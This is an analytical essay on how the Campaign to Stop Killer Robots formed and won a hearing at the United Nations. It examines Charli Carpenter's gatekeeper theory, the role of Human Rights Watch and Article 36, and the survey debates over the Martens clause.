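# Charli Carpenter on how the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gained traction

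## Why autonomous weapons had no campaign before 2012

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants an international treaty banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. It launched in London in April 2013, and about a year later governments were debating the subject at the United Nations in Geneva. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had been following the issue since 2007, and for most of that time she used it as an example of a neglected issue. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she asks why some issues attract global policy attention and others do not. Her interest in that question grew out of her research on children born of wartime rape, a group that human rights organisations had largely overlooked. Her book *'Lost' Causes* (2014)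 covers three other proposed causes: autonomous weapons, amends for civilians harmed in lawful military operations, and a ban on circumcising infant boys.

### The weapons and the treaty

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Government experts in Geneva have worked with much the same description for years, though the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes that they have not formally adopted it.

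Armed drones like those the United States flew over Afghanistan and Pakistan fall outside the definition because a remote pilot watches the video and decides when to fire. Specialists classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine may search and track, but a person must order each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks with nobody supervising or able to stop it. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* puts remotely controlled drones in the first category. A weapon with a human on the loop is harder to classify, but it meets the definition if it will attack unless someone intervenes.

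The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has a general agreement and separate protocols on particular weapons. In Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, said that there were five protocols and that more could be added. Members hold a review conference about every five years and decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

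The consensus rule has not always prevented a ban. At the first review conference, in 1995, members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The NGO Human Rights Watch has compared that decision with the later talks on autonomous weapons, because the lasers were still in development and close to full-scale production. This was a pre-emptive ban, meaning one agreed before a weapon is in wide use.

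### Agenda vetting

Studies of new international rules often begin with the norm entrepreneur, the person or small group that first proposes a rule and seeks backers, and then turn to the governments that must accept it. Carpenter was more interested in the stage between the two, when gatekeepers, the best-connected organisations in a field, choose which proposed issues to adopt. She calls this process "agenda vetting".

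An entrepreneur, often an academic or a small single-issue group, brings a problem to one of these gatekeeper organisations. The staff get more such requests than they can handle, so they weigh each one against their mandate, their budget and the likely reactions of their usual partners and the governments they deal with. If they adopt the issue, they publish on it and raise it with diplomats, and less connected groups take their interest as a sign that the issue is respectable and worth their time. If the gatekeeper declines, those groups mostly stay away too, and the entrepreneur may carry on for years without a campaign.

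The political scientist Clifford Bob had already written about gatekeepers in human rights work. Carpenter built on this by tracing their power to their position among other organisations rather than to their own qualities. Network centrality describes that position by measuring how well connected an organisation is to the others in its network.

An invented network shows why an organisation's position can matter. Organisation H works with five others: P, Q, R, S and T. Q and R also work with each other. N, a group of scientists with a new issue, knows only P. The simplest measure of centrality divides an organisation's number of links by its number of possible partners, here six. H scores 5/6, or about 0.83, while P, Q and R score 2/6 each, and S, T and N score 1/6 each. If N persuades P, the issue can reach Q, R, S and T only through H. If H takes it up, all four hear of it from an organisation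 they already work with. If H does not, the issue stops at P, however good N's case is. Real organisations also read newspapers and make new contacts, so a real gatekeeper in H's position can probably delay an issue more easily than stop it.

### Four weapons compared

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, applied this reasoning to arms control. The article, in the journal *International Organization*, compares landmines and blinding lasers, which had attracted prohibitions, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had not. Depleted uranium is a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells, which critics blame for illness in places where armies have fired them.

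| Weapon | In use when advocates raised it? | Backing from the most connected organisations? | Position in early 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Yes | Yes | Treaty ban, 1997 |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes | CCW ban, 1995 |
| Depleted uranium | Yes | No | No ban |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No ban |

Carpenter argued that it matters which organisations take up an issue, a point she made in *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* (2011), a blog post that accompanied the article. She later named the two that mattered most for weapons, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that acts as guardian of the laws of war. Their presence or absence, she wrote, was the single most important variable in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. The choices of such highly connected organisations match the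 outcomes better than the existence of victims does. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a standard work that Carpenter cites, argued that campaigns form most readily around bodily harm to vulnerable people, and autonomous weapons had not yet harmed anyone. But states banned blinding lasers, which had no population of victims either, while a long history of activism against depleted uranium made no headway despite alleged victims.

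Four cases are too few to show whether gatekeepers made the landmine and laser campaigns succeed or were good at picking campaigns that would have succeeded anyway. Experienced campaigners may have judged depleted uranium a hard issue to win because the medical evidence is disputed. Carpenter called the article a short early version of a larger project, and the obvious next step was to ask the gatekeepers how they chose.

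She did so with Sirin Duygulu, Alexander Montgomery and Anna Rapp in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), also in *International Organization*. The four researchers held focus groups with practitioners in "human security", a field that takes in disarmament, human rights and humanitarian aid. Participants named five sets of factors:

- the attributes of the entrepreneur who brings the issue
- the attributes of the organisation that might adopt it
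- the broader political context
- the attributes of the issue itself
- relations within the network

When practitioners evaluated candidate issues, they cited the last two items on the list much more consistently than the others. Carpenter described practitioners as paying lip service to the whole list. Relations within the network include how a new issue connects to those an organisation already works on, and which other organisations it would have to work with or compete against.

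This partly answers the objection about causation, because it suggests that gatekeepers consider more than an issue's merits or its chances of success. Merits came up just as persistently, though, so it does not show that gatekeepers ignore them. Professionals in a focus group are also explaining their choices in front of colleagues, and their explanations may differ from how they made those choices.

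### Carpenter as an observer

For the case study of autonomous weapons, Carpenter also interviewed campaigners and attended meetings where people argued about the technology. She described one meeting in *Field Reports* (2012), a blog post written after a week at the Chautauqua Institution in New York State with members of a consortium of six ethics centres that studied emerging military technology. She was there as a participant observer, joining in the group's activities in order to study it. The meeting ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what they heard but not who said it, and under her own procedures for protecting research subjects she could describe it only in the broadest outline.

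She also declined to say whether she thought states should ban autonomous weapons. The post describes three positions held at the time: a complete ban, some form of regulation, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that such weapons could make war more humane. Until the case study was complete, she would only ask questions, play devil's advocate, clarify the law and report on the advocates of each side. She later added a practical reason for staying neutral, which was that it kept her access to people on all sides. After finishing the book, she considered herself free to assess the arguments in public and began doing so.

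Carpenter's observations from the years of neglect are more credible because she had not committed herself to the cause when she recorded its failure. However, because of confidentiality, her published accounts of the refusals do not name the organisations that turned the scientists away, so it is hard to ask those organisations for their version.

### Warnings and refusals, 2004 to 2011

Carpenter's texts date the first warnings variously to 2004, 2007 and 2009. Each date has a real event behind it.

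The earliest call for a ban came from two physicists, Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, Gubrud recalled that their 2004 article, *Anticipating military nanotechnology*, declared that "Autonomous 'killer robots' should be prohibited" and that a human should make the decision to attack. The title mentions nanotechnology rather than robots, which may help explain why disarmament groups did not respond quickly. Gubrud traced his interest to 1988, when a US Navy air defence system shot down an Iranian airliner. He wrote that when he first talked about banning killer robots, "people would mostly stare."

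In 2007 the warnings reached a wider public. That August, Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield who was well known in Britain as a judge on the television series *Robot Wars*, published *Robot wars are a reality* in the Guardian, calling the idea of a robot deciding to kill people "terrifying". The philosopher Robert Sparrow's paper "Killer Robots" appeared the same year. Carpenter is evidently referring to these warnings when she writes that NGOs launched their campaign in 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

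The third date is 2009. That September, Altmann, Sharkey, Sparrow and the philosopher Peter Asaro, who had been reading one another's papers, met in Sheffield, one of them remotely, and formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In her World Politics Review essay, Carpenter writes that ICRAC had been raising concerns since 2004, five years before it existed. The confusion probably arose because Altmann co-wrote the 2004 article and also co-founded the committee.

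ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on the international community to begin discussing arms control for military robots. It proposed considering a ban on autonomous weapons, as well as limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled ones and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and on robot weapons in space. A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin, where a majority adopted a longer statement and 21 people signed it. Other participants disagreed with the text or could not sign because of their employers. Most of the signatories were academics, and none gave an affiliation with a major disarmament or human rights organisation.

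The larger organisations knew about the issue. The Guardian's *Robot warfare* (2010) listed Red Cross representatives, human rights lawyers and peace activists among the participants in Berlin. But when ICRAC asked for help from humanitarian disarmament groups, which campaign to restrict weapons such as landmines and cluster munitions because of the harm they do to people, the groups refused. Carpenter explains why in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an essay defending the later campaign against charges of scaremongering. Journalists had been illustrating stories on military robots with the Terminator since at least 2007, and campaigners feared that the public would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. Carpenter reports in her book that one campaigner told her in 2009, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Others said that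 people in war zones faced more serious threats, and that nobody had yet built or deployed the weapons.

Campaigners had some reason to fear ridicule. The Register (2010), a British technology news site, responded to the Berlin meeting by writing that "nobody serious has paid Sharkey and his robofear concerns any attention." In the focus groups' terms, the fact that the weapons did not yet exist is an attribute of the issue, while the fear of looking foolish to governments and colleagues is at least as much about an organisation's relations with others. The campaigners Carpenter spoke to gave both reasons, and her evidence does not show which mattered more.

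One NGO, the London group Landmine Action, had spoken up before ICRAC existed. In March 2008, Oneindia's *Anti-landmine campaigners to protest against "war robots"* relayed a *New Scientist* report that the group wanted a treaty against robots that could decide to kill, modeled on the landmine ban. Engadget's *British group campaigns against autonomous death-bots* quoted its spokesman, Richard Moyes: "humans, not sensors, should make targeting decisions." The group saw the robots as similar to landmines and to cluster bombs with automatic functions, which it was also campaigning against.

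Carpenter knew of this, since her 2011 article cites the *New Scientist* report. Yet she writes in her book that no NGO had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda as late as spring 2011, which may be true if "formally" is read strictly. The Good Authority essay credits the first NGO call for a ban to Article 36, a small weapons-law organisation that Moyes later helped to run. Article 36 made its call in 2012, so that claim looks wrong by four years. Her theory still holds up fairly well, because an NGO with experience of a successful weapons ban had named the problem and no broad campaign followed.

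The scientists' own history also suggests that they were not refused quite as completely as the story implies. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, do not mention being turned away. They recall that Moyes approached them early on, shared many of their concerns and discussed the matter with other NGOs. The omission is only weak evidence against Carpenter's account, because they were writing an editorial within weeks of the campaign's launch and were unlikely to air grievances against new partners there. The editorial does show that ICRAC had a sympathetic contact in the disarmament world during at least part of the period of neglect. Then, in February 2012, Human Rights Watch contacted the committee to ask how its concerns related to the laws of war.

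## How Human Rights Watch's decision produced a coalition, 2012 to 2013

When Human Rights Watch contacted the scientists of ICRAC in February 2012, its arms staff had known about autonomous weapons for some time but had done little about them. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) quotes Mary Wareham, later the campaign's first coordinator, as saying that the subject appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011, which colleagues then passed around for about a year "with no particular urgency". By April 2013 the organisation was coordinating an international coalition on the subject.

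### From a memo to a founding meeting

Article 36, which Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash founded in 2011, called publicly for a ban before Human Rights Watch did. Carpenter dates the call to April 2012, but Boillot dates it to March in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper for Article 36, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date it to 5 March.

In *Networks in Arms*, a May 2012 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter observed that most weapons campaigners worked on a single weapon, competed for money and attention, and had few links with one another. Article 36, a newcomer, worked on several weapons at once, and its founders knew people at Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and the United Nations from their years working on landmines and cluster munitions. Carpenter thought it might be able to "kick-start campaigns around neglected weapons".

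On 19 October 2012, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Passing the Baton*, an essay she wrote when she stepped down as coordinator in 2021, Wareham recalls that Human Rights Watch invited about a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They agreed to campaign for a pre-emptive ban, though they had no funds, staff or website. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November. The October date is more likely right, because the campaign published it within six months and Wareham also remembers the meeting as being in October.

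### "Losing Humanity" and the argument over its frame

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. The 50-page report was mainly the work of Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer with posts at both. Human Rights Watch said in its announcement that autonomous weapons could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack's harm to civilians would outweigh its military advantage. It added that the weapons would feel no compassion, that dictators could turn them on their own people, and that it would be hard to hold anyone legally responsible for what they did. The two organisations wanted a treaty and national laws to prohibit the development, production and use of such weapons. Many experts expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch,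 argued for acting before governments had invested too much to give the technology up.

Carpenter responded the same day on Duck of Minerva, before she had read the report closely, and called the organisation's decision to take up the issue "a watershed moment". She gave three reasons:

- Human Rights Watch was so central and so credible that it would bring visibility and legitimacy to what had been a fringe issue.
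- A full report takes more thought and money than a press release or a line on a website, so it suggested that the organisation meant to lead a coalition.
- The report sharpened the frame. Earlier critics had often mixed autonomous weapons up with drones and had objected to them on many different grounds. Human Rights Watch separated the two and concentrated on protecting civilians, the argument that Carpenter thought likeliest to reach humanitarian lawyers and militaries.

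A commenter signing as "Mark" objected to the choice of frame. He was almost certainly Mark Gubrud, co-author of the 2004 article that first called for a ban. The commenter linked to his own essay, and Gubrud (2012) made the same case on ICRAC's website the same day in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, using nearly the same phrase about a human right not to be killed "on the decision of machines".

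Gubrud's objection starts from the laws of war, which allow an attack that is expected to harm civilians if the harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. An autonomous weapon that harmed no more civilians than the alternatives would therefore be hard to ban on the ground of civilian harm. In the essay, he compares a 500-pound bomb dropped on a building where civilians may be present with a robot that can recognise a particular person, and concedes that the robot might well kill fewer bystanders. If the worry is civilian casualties, he argues, the remedy is regulation and cautious deployment until the technology is good enough. He wanted a ban to rest on a new principle, that machines must not decide to use force against people, which would hold however accurate they became.

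Carpenter did not dispute the merits, but replied that experienced campaigners use the part of an argument most likely to work on a particular audience, whether governments they want to change or organisations they want as partners. Human Rights Watch's mandate also obliged it to speak in terms of human rights and humanitarian law. She expected other groups to join and bring their own perspectives.

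Gubrud's main point holds, since a frame that attracts partners may still be a weak basis for a treaty. But Carpenter was right that the arguments would multiply, and they did within five months. At the London launch, Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the landmine campaign, said that leaving life-or-death decisions to machines "crosses a fundamental moral line". Noel Sharkey of ICRAC warned that enemies could hack or jam the weapons, while Goose spoke only about civilians and the law.

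### The London launch and the founding members

The campaign held a conference for NGOs in London on 22 April 2013 and launched publicly the next day. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) describes a press conference, a briefing in Parliament and a talking robot named David Wreckham, which handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. At the briefing, Lord West, a retired admiral, said that machines choosing targets should be illegal worldwide. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* reports that the Ministry of Defence told reporters it had "no plans to replace skilled military personnel with fully autonomous systems".

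Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) lists the nine organisations on the steering committee and describes their earlier work. Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, the legal research and long experience from its work on the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Article 36 organised the London events. Nash had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, the NGO alliance behind the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and Moyes had co-chaired it. ICRAC brought Sharkey and others who could explain the technology, as well as Altmann, who had studied how to verify disarmament agreements.

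Several of the others were veterans of the landmine campaign. Williams joined through the Nobel Women's Initiative, which she had founded with five other laureates. Mines Action Canada was the landmine campaign's Canadian partner, and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan had helped persuade the Japanese government to give up landmines. The remaining members were the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Pugwash Conferences and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The ICRC, the other leading gatekeeper in Carpenter's account, was not a member.

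### Carpenter's figures and the order of events

Carpenter writes in her World Politics Review essay that nine well-known organisations joined the steering committee within a month of the report. Thirty NGOs then attended the London conference, and 29 organisations had signed up by mid-May. The campaign's records confirm that the committee had nine members by April 2013, but seven of them had founded the campaign in October 2012, so at most two can have joined after the report appeared.

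The figure of 30 matches the accounts the campaign and Article 36 published after the conference, which also mention about 65 participants, most of them from Britain. The launch press release lists 60 people from 33 NGOs. These records end too early to confirm the figure of 29 signatories, but it is plausible given the attendance in London. When Wareham stepped down in March 2021, the campaign had 172 member organisations in 62 countries.

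The order of events is a bigger problem for Carpenter's account than the totals. The report cannot have recruited organisations that had already agreed to campaign, even if the founding meeting took place on 17 November. But her theory requires only that a gatekeeper's decision came before the coalition, and Human Rights Watch had evidently decided by October, since it convened the meeting.

The mechanism looks different, though. Human Rights Watch approached the founders directly, so they did not need a gatekeeper's interest as a sign that the issue was respectable. Wareham described them as "like-minded NGOs that HRW had worked with on cluster munitions". Some had also shown an interest before Human Rights Watch did. Williams called for a ban in a journal article in April 2011, and IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots a month later. *Losing Humanity* may have worked as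 a signal for the groups that came to London in April, but the core of the coalition formed by invitation among people who knew one another. Carpenter seems not to have known this when she wrote on 19 November, a month after the coalition formed, that Human Rights Watch appeared to be "positioning itself to lead" one.

### Did Human Rights Watch lead or follow?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think influence often runs from smaller organisations to the supposed gatekeepers. They call the campaign a puzzle for existing theories. The weapons had no victims, and no government had offered to sponsor a ban as Canada had done for landmines. Some respected figures thought robots might reduce civilian deaths. Disarmament groups were already running campaigns against nuclear weapons and against the use of explosive weapons in populated areas.

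Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen compared six disarmament campaigns, using interviews, career histories and the links between organisations' websites, and found many of the same organisations and people at the centre of one campaign after another. They think this happens because staff whose campaign has ended still have expertise, contacts and a method that has worked, and look for another weapon to campaign against. Whoever starts first has the most say over how to define the problem and what to demand, which they call "issue-control". A large organisation may therefore take up an issue to avoid being left out after a smaller one has done so. On their reading, Article 36's call for a ban pushed Human Rights Watch to act on a memo it had been neglecting. Its staff knew how to campaign for bans (Wareham told the researchers, "What we do is humanitarian disarmament"), so it then favoured a ban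 over detailed regulation.

The evidence that the same people moved from campaign to campaign is strong, but the evidence for competition is weaker. Human Rights Watch had contacted ICRAC before Article 36 called for a ban, so it was already acting, though slowly. It then brought in Article 36 as a founding member, and Article 36 ran the London launch. This does not look much like rivalry, although organisations that cooperate can still each want to control how an issue is framed.

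Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also say that ICRAC wanted regulation rather than a ban. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's 2009 mission statement, which proposed considering a ban. Bolton (2013), in *ICRAC Delivers Statement to States Parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons*, also told governments that ICRAC had been urging them to discuss a prohibition since 2009. Spare staff and money don't easily explain why a third campaign was launched while two others were under way, because Laura Boillot of Article 36 told the researchers that running all three had made resources scarce.

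When they mapped the links between members' websites, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest centrality score in the campaign. Yet in June 2017 its disarmament website had 28 mentions of killer robots and 228 of the nuclear ban negotiations. A well-connected organisation can evidently join a campaign and put little work into it. But the map covers only the campaign's members after the launch, so it does not show which organisation was most central to the wider field in 2012.

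### Why not depleted uranium or drones?

Carpenter asks why campaigners chose a weapon that did not yet exist over depleted uranium, which people said had harmed thousands. In a later post on Duck of Minerva, she cites an estimate by the International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons that Iraq had absorbed 400,000 kilograms of the metal. Iraq had by then joined a handful of governments calling for a ban, whereas the founders of the killer robots campaign had no government support in 2012.

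Her 2012 post on Article 36 suggests an answer. Campaigners on landmines, cluster munitions and small arms had close ties to organisations like Human Rights Watch, while opponents of depleted uranium had close ties to peace and environmental groups. This fits Carpenter's theory, but it fits her critics' equally well, because the veterans of earlier campaigns had little history with the depleted uranium groups.

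Armed drones are a harder case for Carpenter to explain. For *Targeting Drones*, a doctoral dissertation that she supervised, Nylen (2021) studied the groups opposing drones through 300 documents, 38 interviews and fieldwork in several places. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International took up the issue with prominent reports as early as 2010. Non-governmental counts put civilian deaths from US strikes since 2001 at between 737 and 1,551. The Open Society Foundations also funded activism against drones so widely that activists felt no competition for grants. Even so, more than a decade of activism produced no campaign with a common message.

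The groups could not agree on what was wrong with drones. Some wanted to ban them, while others, including Amnesty, wanted governments to use them lawfully. After a US drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, one media adviser tried to arrange a joint statement. More than a month later the groups still had not issued one, partly because Human Rights Watch and Amnesty hesitated to call the strike illegal. Activists told Nylen that killer robots were much easier to present as simply bad.

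Nylen adds that groups with less money and influence, such as grassroots activists in Pakistan, can also vet large organisations, a process the dissertation calls "inverse vetting". These groups can strengthen or weaken a large organisation's frame by agreeing or refusing to work with it.

The drone case shows that a gatekeeper's backing is not enough to produce a campaign. It counts less against the fuller account in Carpenter's November 2012 post, which said that how an organisation adopts an issue matters as much as whether it does. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, but with drones it objected to particular uses. Several organisations can support a ban without first agreeing on which uses are lawful.

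Frustration over drones may also have helped the new campaign. In Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, the law professor Chris Jenks says that much of the campaign began in "post-drone angst" among groups disappointed by the outcome of the drone debate. Nylen's interviews give this some support, but Jenks is a critic of the campaign, and most of its founders had previously worked on landmines and cluster munitions.

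### Why Human Rights Watch changed its mind

In *'Lost' Causes*, Carpenter says the turning point was a September 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, that made autonomous weapons a valid concern for disarmament groups. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find this unconvincing. Kellenberger discussed cyberwarfare and drones first and asked his audience to consider whether autonomous systems might reduce harm to civilians. But Human Rights Watch's planning memo dates from the following month, so the speech may have helped put the issue on the organization's list even though it did not call for a ban. If so, one gatekeeper influenced another, which fits Carpenter's theory but doesn't explain why the ICRC had become interested.

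Another explanation is personal ties. Williams is married to Goose. She had called for a ban six months before the memo, and she commented extensively on the draft of *Losing Humanity*. Moyes and Nash had worked with the same arms division for years. The issue had changed little since 2009, when campaigners were dismissing it as science fiction, but the people asking for a ban now included old colleagues as well as scientists from outside the field.

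Carpenter's focus groups also emphasised relations within the network, but this account makes trust between particular people more important than the number of links an organisation has. Knowing one another was not enough either. Moyes had wanted a campaign in 2008 but found little support, even in his own organisation, when many of the people who later founded the killer robots campaign were still working on cluster munitions.

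## How the campaign argued against a weapon not yet in use, 2013 to 2018

Earlier campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost limbs to landmines or cluster munitions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began with experienced organisers but had no victims to introduce. It still got a hearing at the United Nations within weeks of its launch.

### The move to the United Nations

Governments first debated autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, in a session that opened on 27 May 2013. They were responding to a report by Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur (an independent expert) on unlawful killings. Small Wars Journal quotes Heyns as ranking armed robots with gunpowder and nuclear bombs. Governments then took up the subject under the CCW, the treaty they had used to ban blinding lasers. In November 2013 its members agreed to hold a meeting of experts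 in May 2014.

Carpenter attended that meeting and described it in her 2014 essay for Good Authority. Delegates from 87 countries heard conflicting advice from 17 lawyers, roboticists and ethicists. Campaigners asked for "meaningful human control" over every decision to attack a target, in police operations as well as in war. In *Campaigner's Kit* (Hunt, 2019), a handbook for the campaign's members, Mary Wareham calls this the positive way of framing the demand for a ban. According to *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016), CCW members had held three such meetings by October 2016.

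In a March 2015 post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter credited a "savvy and well-organized" network of NGOs with putting the issue on the UN's agenda. That probably gives the network too much credit in the case of the Human Rights Council. The Council's session opened less than five weeks after the campaign's London launch, so Heyns must have been working on his report before the launch, although the founders may have been in touch with him. The claim is more plausible for the CCW. E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* says that few diplomats discussed such weapons before the campaign's "prodding" began.

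Carpenter had been an uncommitted observer in 2012, but in 2014 she went to Geneva as a consultant to Article 36, one of the campaign's founders, and spoke at a side event. She said she was there to present evidence about public opinion, not to take a position on what it meant for the law.

### Who has to prove what

Carpenter set out her view of the debate in *Beware the Killer Robots*, published in Foreign Affairs in July 2013, which drew on her own opinion survey and the campaign's strategy. Campaigners said that robots could not meet the legal tests for protecting civilians, while supporters said that machines without fear or anger would do better than soldiers. Neither side had any data, because nobody had used the weapons.

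In a summary of the article, Carpenter wrote that the argument was therefore turning to two other questions. One was whether governments must show that a new weapon meets humanitarian standards or critics must show that it does not. The other was whether it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, even if the machine is accurate and lawful. She thought both were partly questions of values, but that past international practice could help answer them and favoured caution in each case.

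While evidence is missing, the side that has to prove its case loses. Critics can't prove harm when the weapon has no victims, and governments can't prove safety without data. International law already puts some of this burden on governments by requiring them to review new weapons, though Noel Sharkey warns in the handbook that Hunt compiled that not every country will be able to review autonomous ones. But a government can hardly produce battlefield evidence for a weapon it isn't allowed to use, so critics who will accept only that evidence are in effect demanding a ban.

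The moral question avoids this difficulty because no performance data could settle it, but it does require some agreement on what counts as a machine's decision. A commenter with links to the US Air Force's drone community told Carpenter that guided missiles already made some choices on their own and that autonomy was a matter of degree. She agreed, and expected any treaty negotiators to argue about where on that scale to draw the line. She noted that a weapon that can fire without a person's consent is very different from one that a person cannot veto.

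### Weapons banned before they spread

Some critics thought the campaign was wasting its time because the weapons were inevitable. Carpenter attributed one version of this view to Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who had written about the need to stay ahead in a coming arms race. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wanted governments to focus on making the machines behave as humanely as possible.

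Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva during the May 2014 meeting that no military technology is inevitable. Her main examples were blinding lasers and expanding bullets. Several governments had invested in blinding lasers, which had military uses, but banned them anyway. Expanding, or "dum-dum," bullets flatten on impact and leave larger wounds. Britain had used them in colonial wars, but the Hague conference of 1899 prohibited them before armies used them widely against one another. Carpenter cites research that found wide respect for the ban in war, though police and hunters still use such bullets.

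These cases refute the claim that governments always deploy whatever they can build. They are weaker evidence that autonomous weapons can be banned, as several readers of the post pointed out. The laser protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind, so a laser that blinds someone by accident is still legal, and the Pentagon helped draft the text. One reader said the United States had accepted another CCW protocol, a ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because it was not making any. Another reader thought autonomous weapons were much more useful than dum-dums or lasers, so chemical weapons might be a better comparison.

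The technology also differs, because inspectors can examine a bullet, whereas autonomy can come from software added to an existing weapon. The commenter with the Air Force links had argued similarly in 2013 that a taboo would be hard to enforce against combinations of openly available computing and communications technology.

### The Martens clause and the 2013 survey

Campaigners supported their moral argument with the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague conference of 1899. When the laws of war have no specific rule for a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of principles drawn from established custom, basic humanity and "the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch cited the clause in *Losing Humanity*, arguing that the idea of machines killing without human supervision shocked many people.

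The Martens Clause suited a campaign that had no victims to point to, because people can find a weapon unacceptable before anyone has used it. But lawyers disagree about what the clause requires. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that general principles of law still apply where treaties have gaps, so public opinion would carry little legal weight.

Human Rights Watch had offered only anecdotes about public opinion, so Carpenter commissioned questions in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on characteristics such as age, race, income and party. She published the first results in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013). Of the respondents, 55% opposed autonomous weapons (nearly 40% strongly), 26% supported them and 18% were unsure. In answer to a second question, 53% backed the campaign for a ban.

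Carpenter also tested whether the campaign's language was frightening people. As she explains in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?*, she asked half the sample about robotic "weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". She also varied the question about the ban, using either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the test could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

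Respondents then explained their answers in their own words. Carpenter presented these comments in Geneva, where opponents of a ban were arguing that public opinion was fickle and might reflect self-interest or hype. In her Good Authority report on the meeting, she wrote that respondents who opposed the weapons mostly gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and the danger to civilians. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Hardly anyone made the experts' argument that robots would commit fewer war crimes.

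She also reported that military personnel opposed the weapons more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. That would weaken any defense of the weapons made on the troops' behalf, but a representative sample of 1,000 adults includes only a handful of people on active duty, so the finding needs a much larger military sample.

Carpenter acknowledged that a survey of Americans could not represent world opinion. Later polls have covered more countries. Hunt's handbook cites a December 2018 survey in 26 countries in which more than 60% of respondents opposed killer robots. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines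 making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that use, but their objection did not extend broadly to the other five.

### Horowitz's experiment

In 2016 Horowitz published an experiment in the journal *Research & Politics* to find out how firm American opposition was. One group answered a question much like Carpenter's, with no further context. In that group, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other groups first read about circumstances in which the weapons might be used. Some were told that the weapons would protect US troops. Some were told that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not.

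Support rose when the description made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to argue from public opposition that the weapons violated the Martens clause.

Carpenter responded the same month in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that the experiment had led people towards an answer by having them assume benefits that nobody had demonstrated, but not imagine the malfunctions or dead civilians that her own respondents had raised. Above all, she thought it measured when people would set aside a moral objection for practical reasons, which did not show that they had no objection. She compared it to asking about torture in a scenario where torture is certain to stop a bomb.

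Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had described the weapons favourably because Carpenter's survey had already shown that people started out opposed, and he wanted to see whether that opposition would hold. He added that most people know little about the subject, so their first answers may not be settled opinions, and that someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. In a longer version of the reply, Horowitz questioned whether the Martens clause excludes judgements about consequences, since a person's moral reason for supporting a weapon may be that it would save lives.

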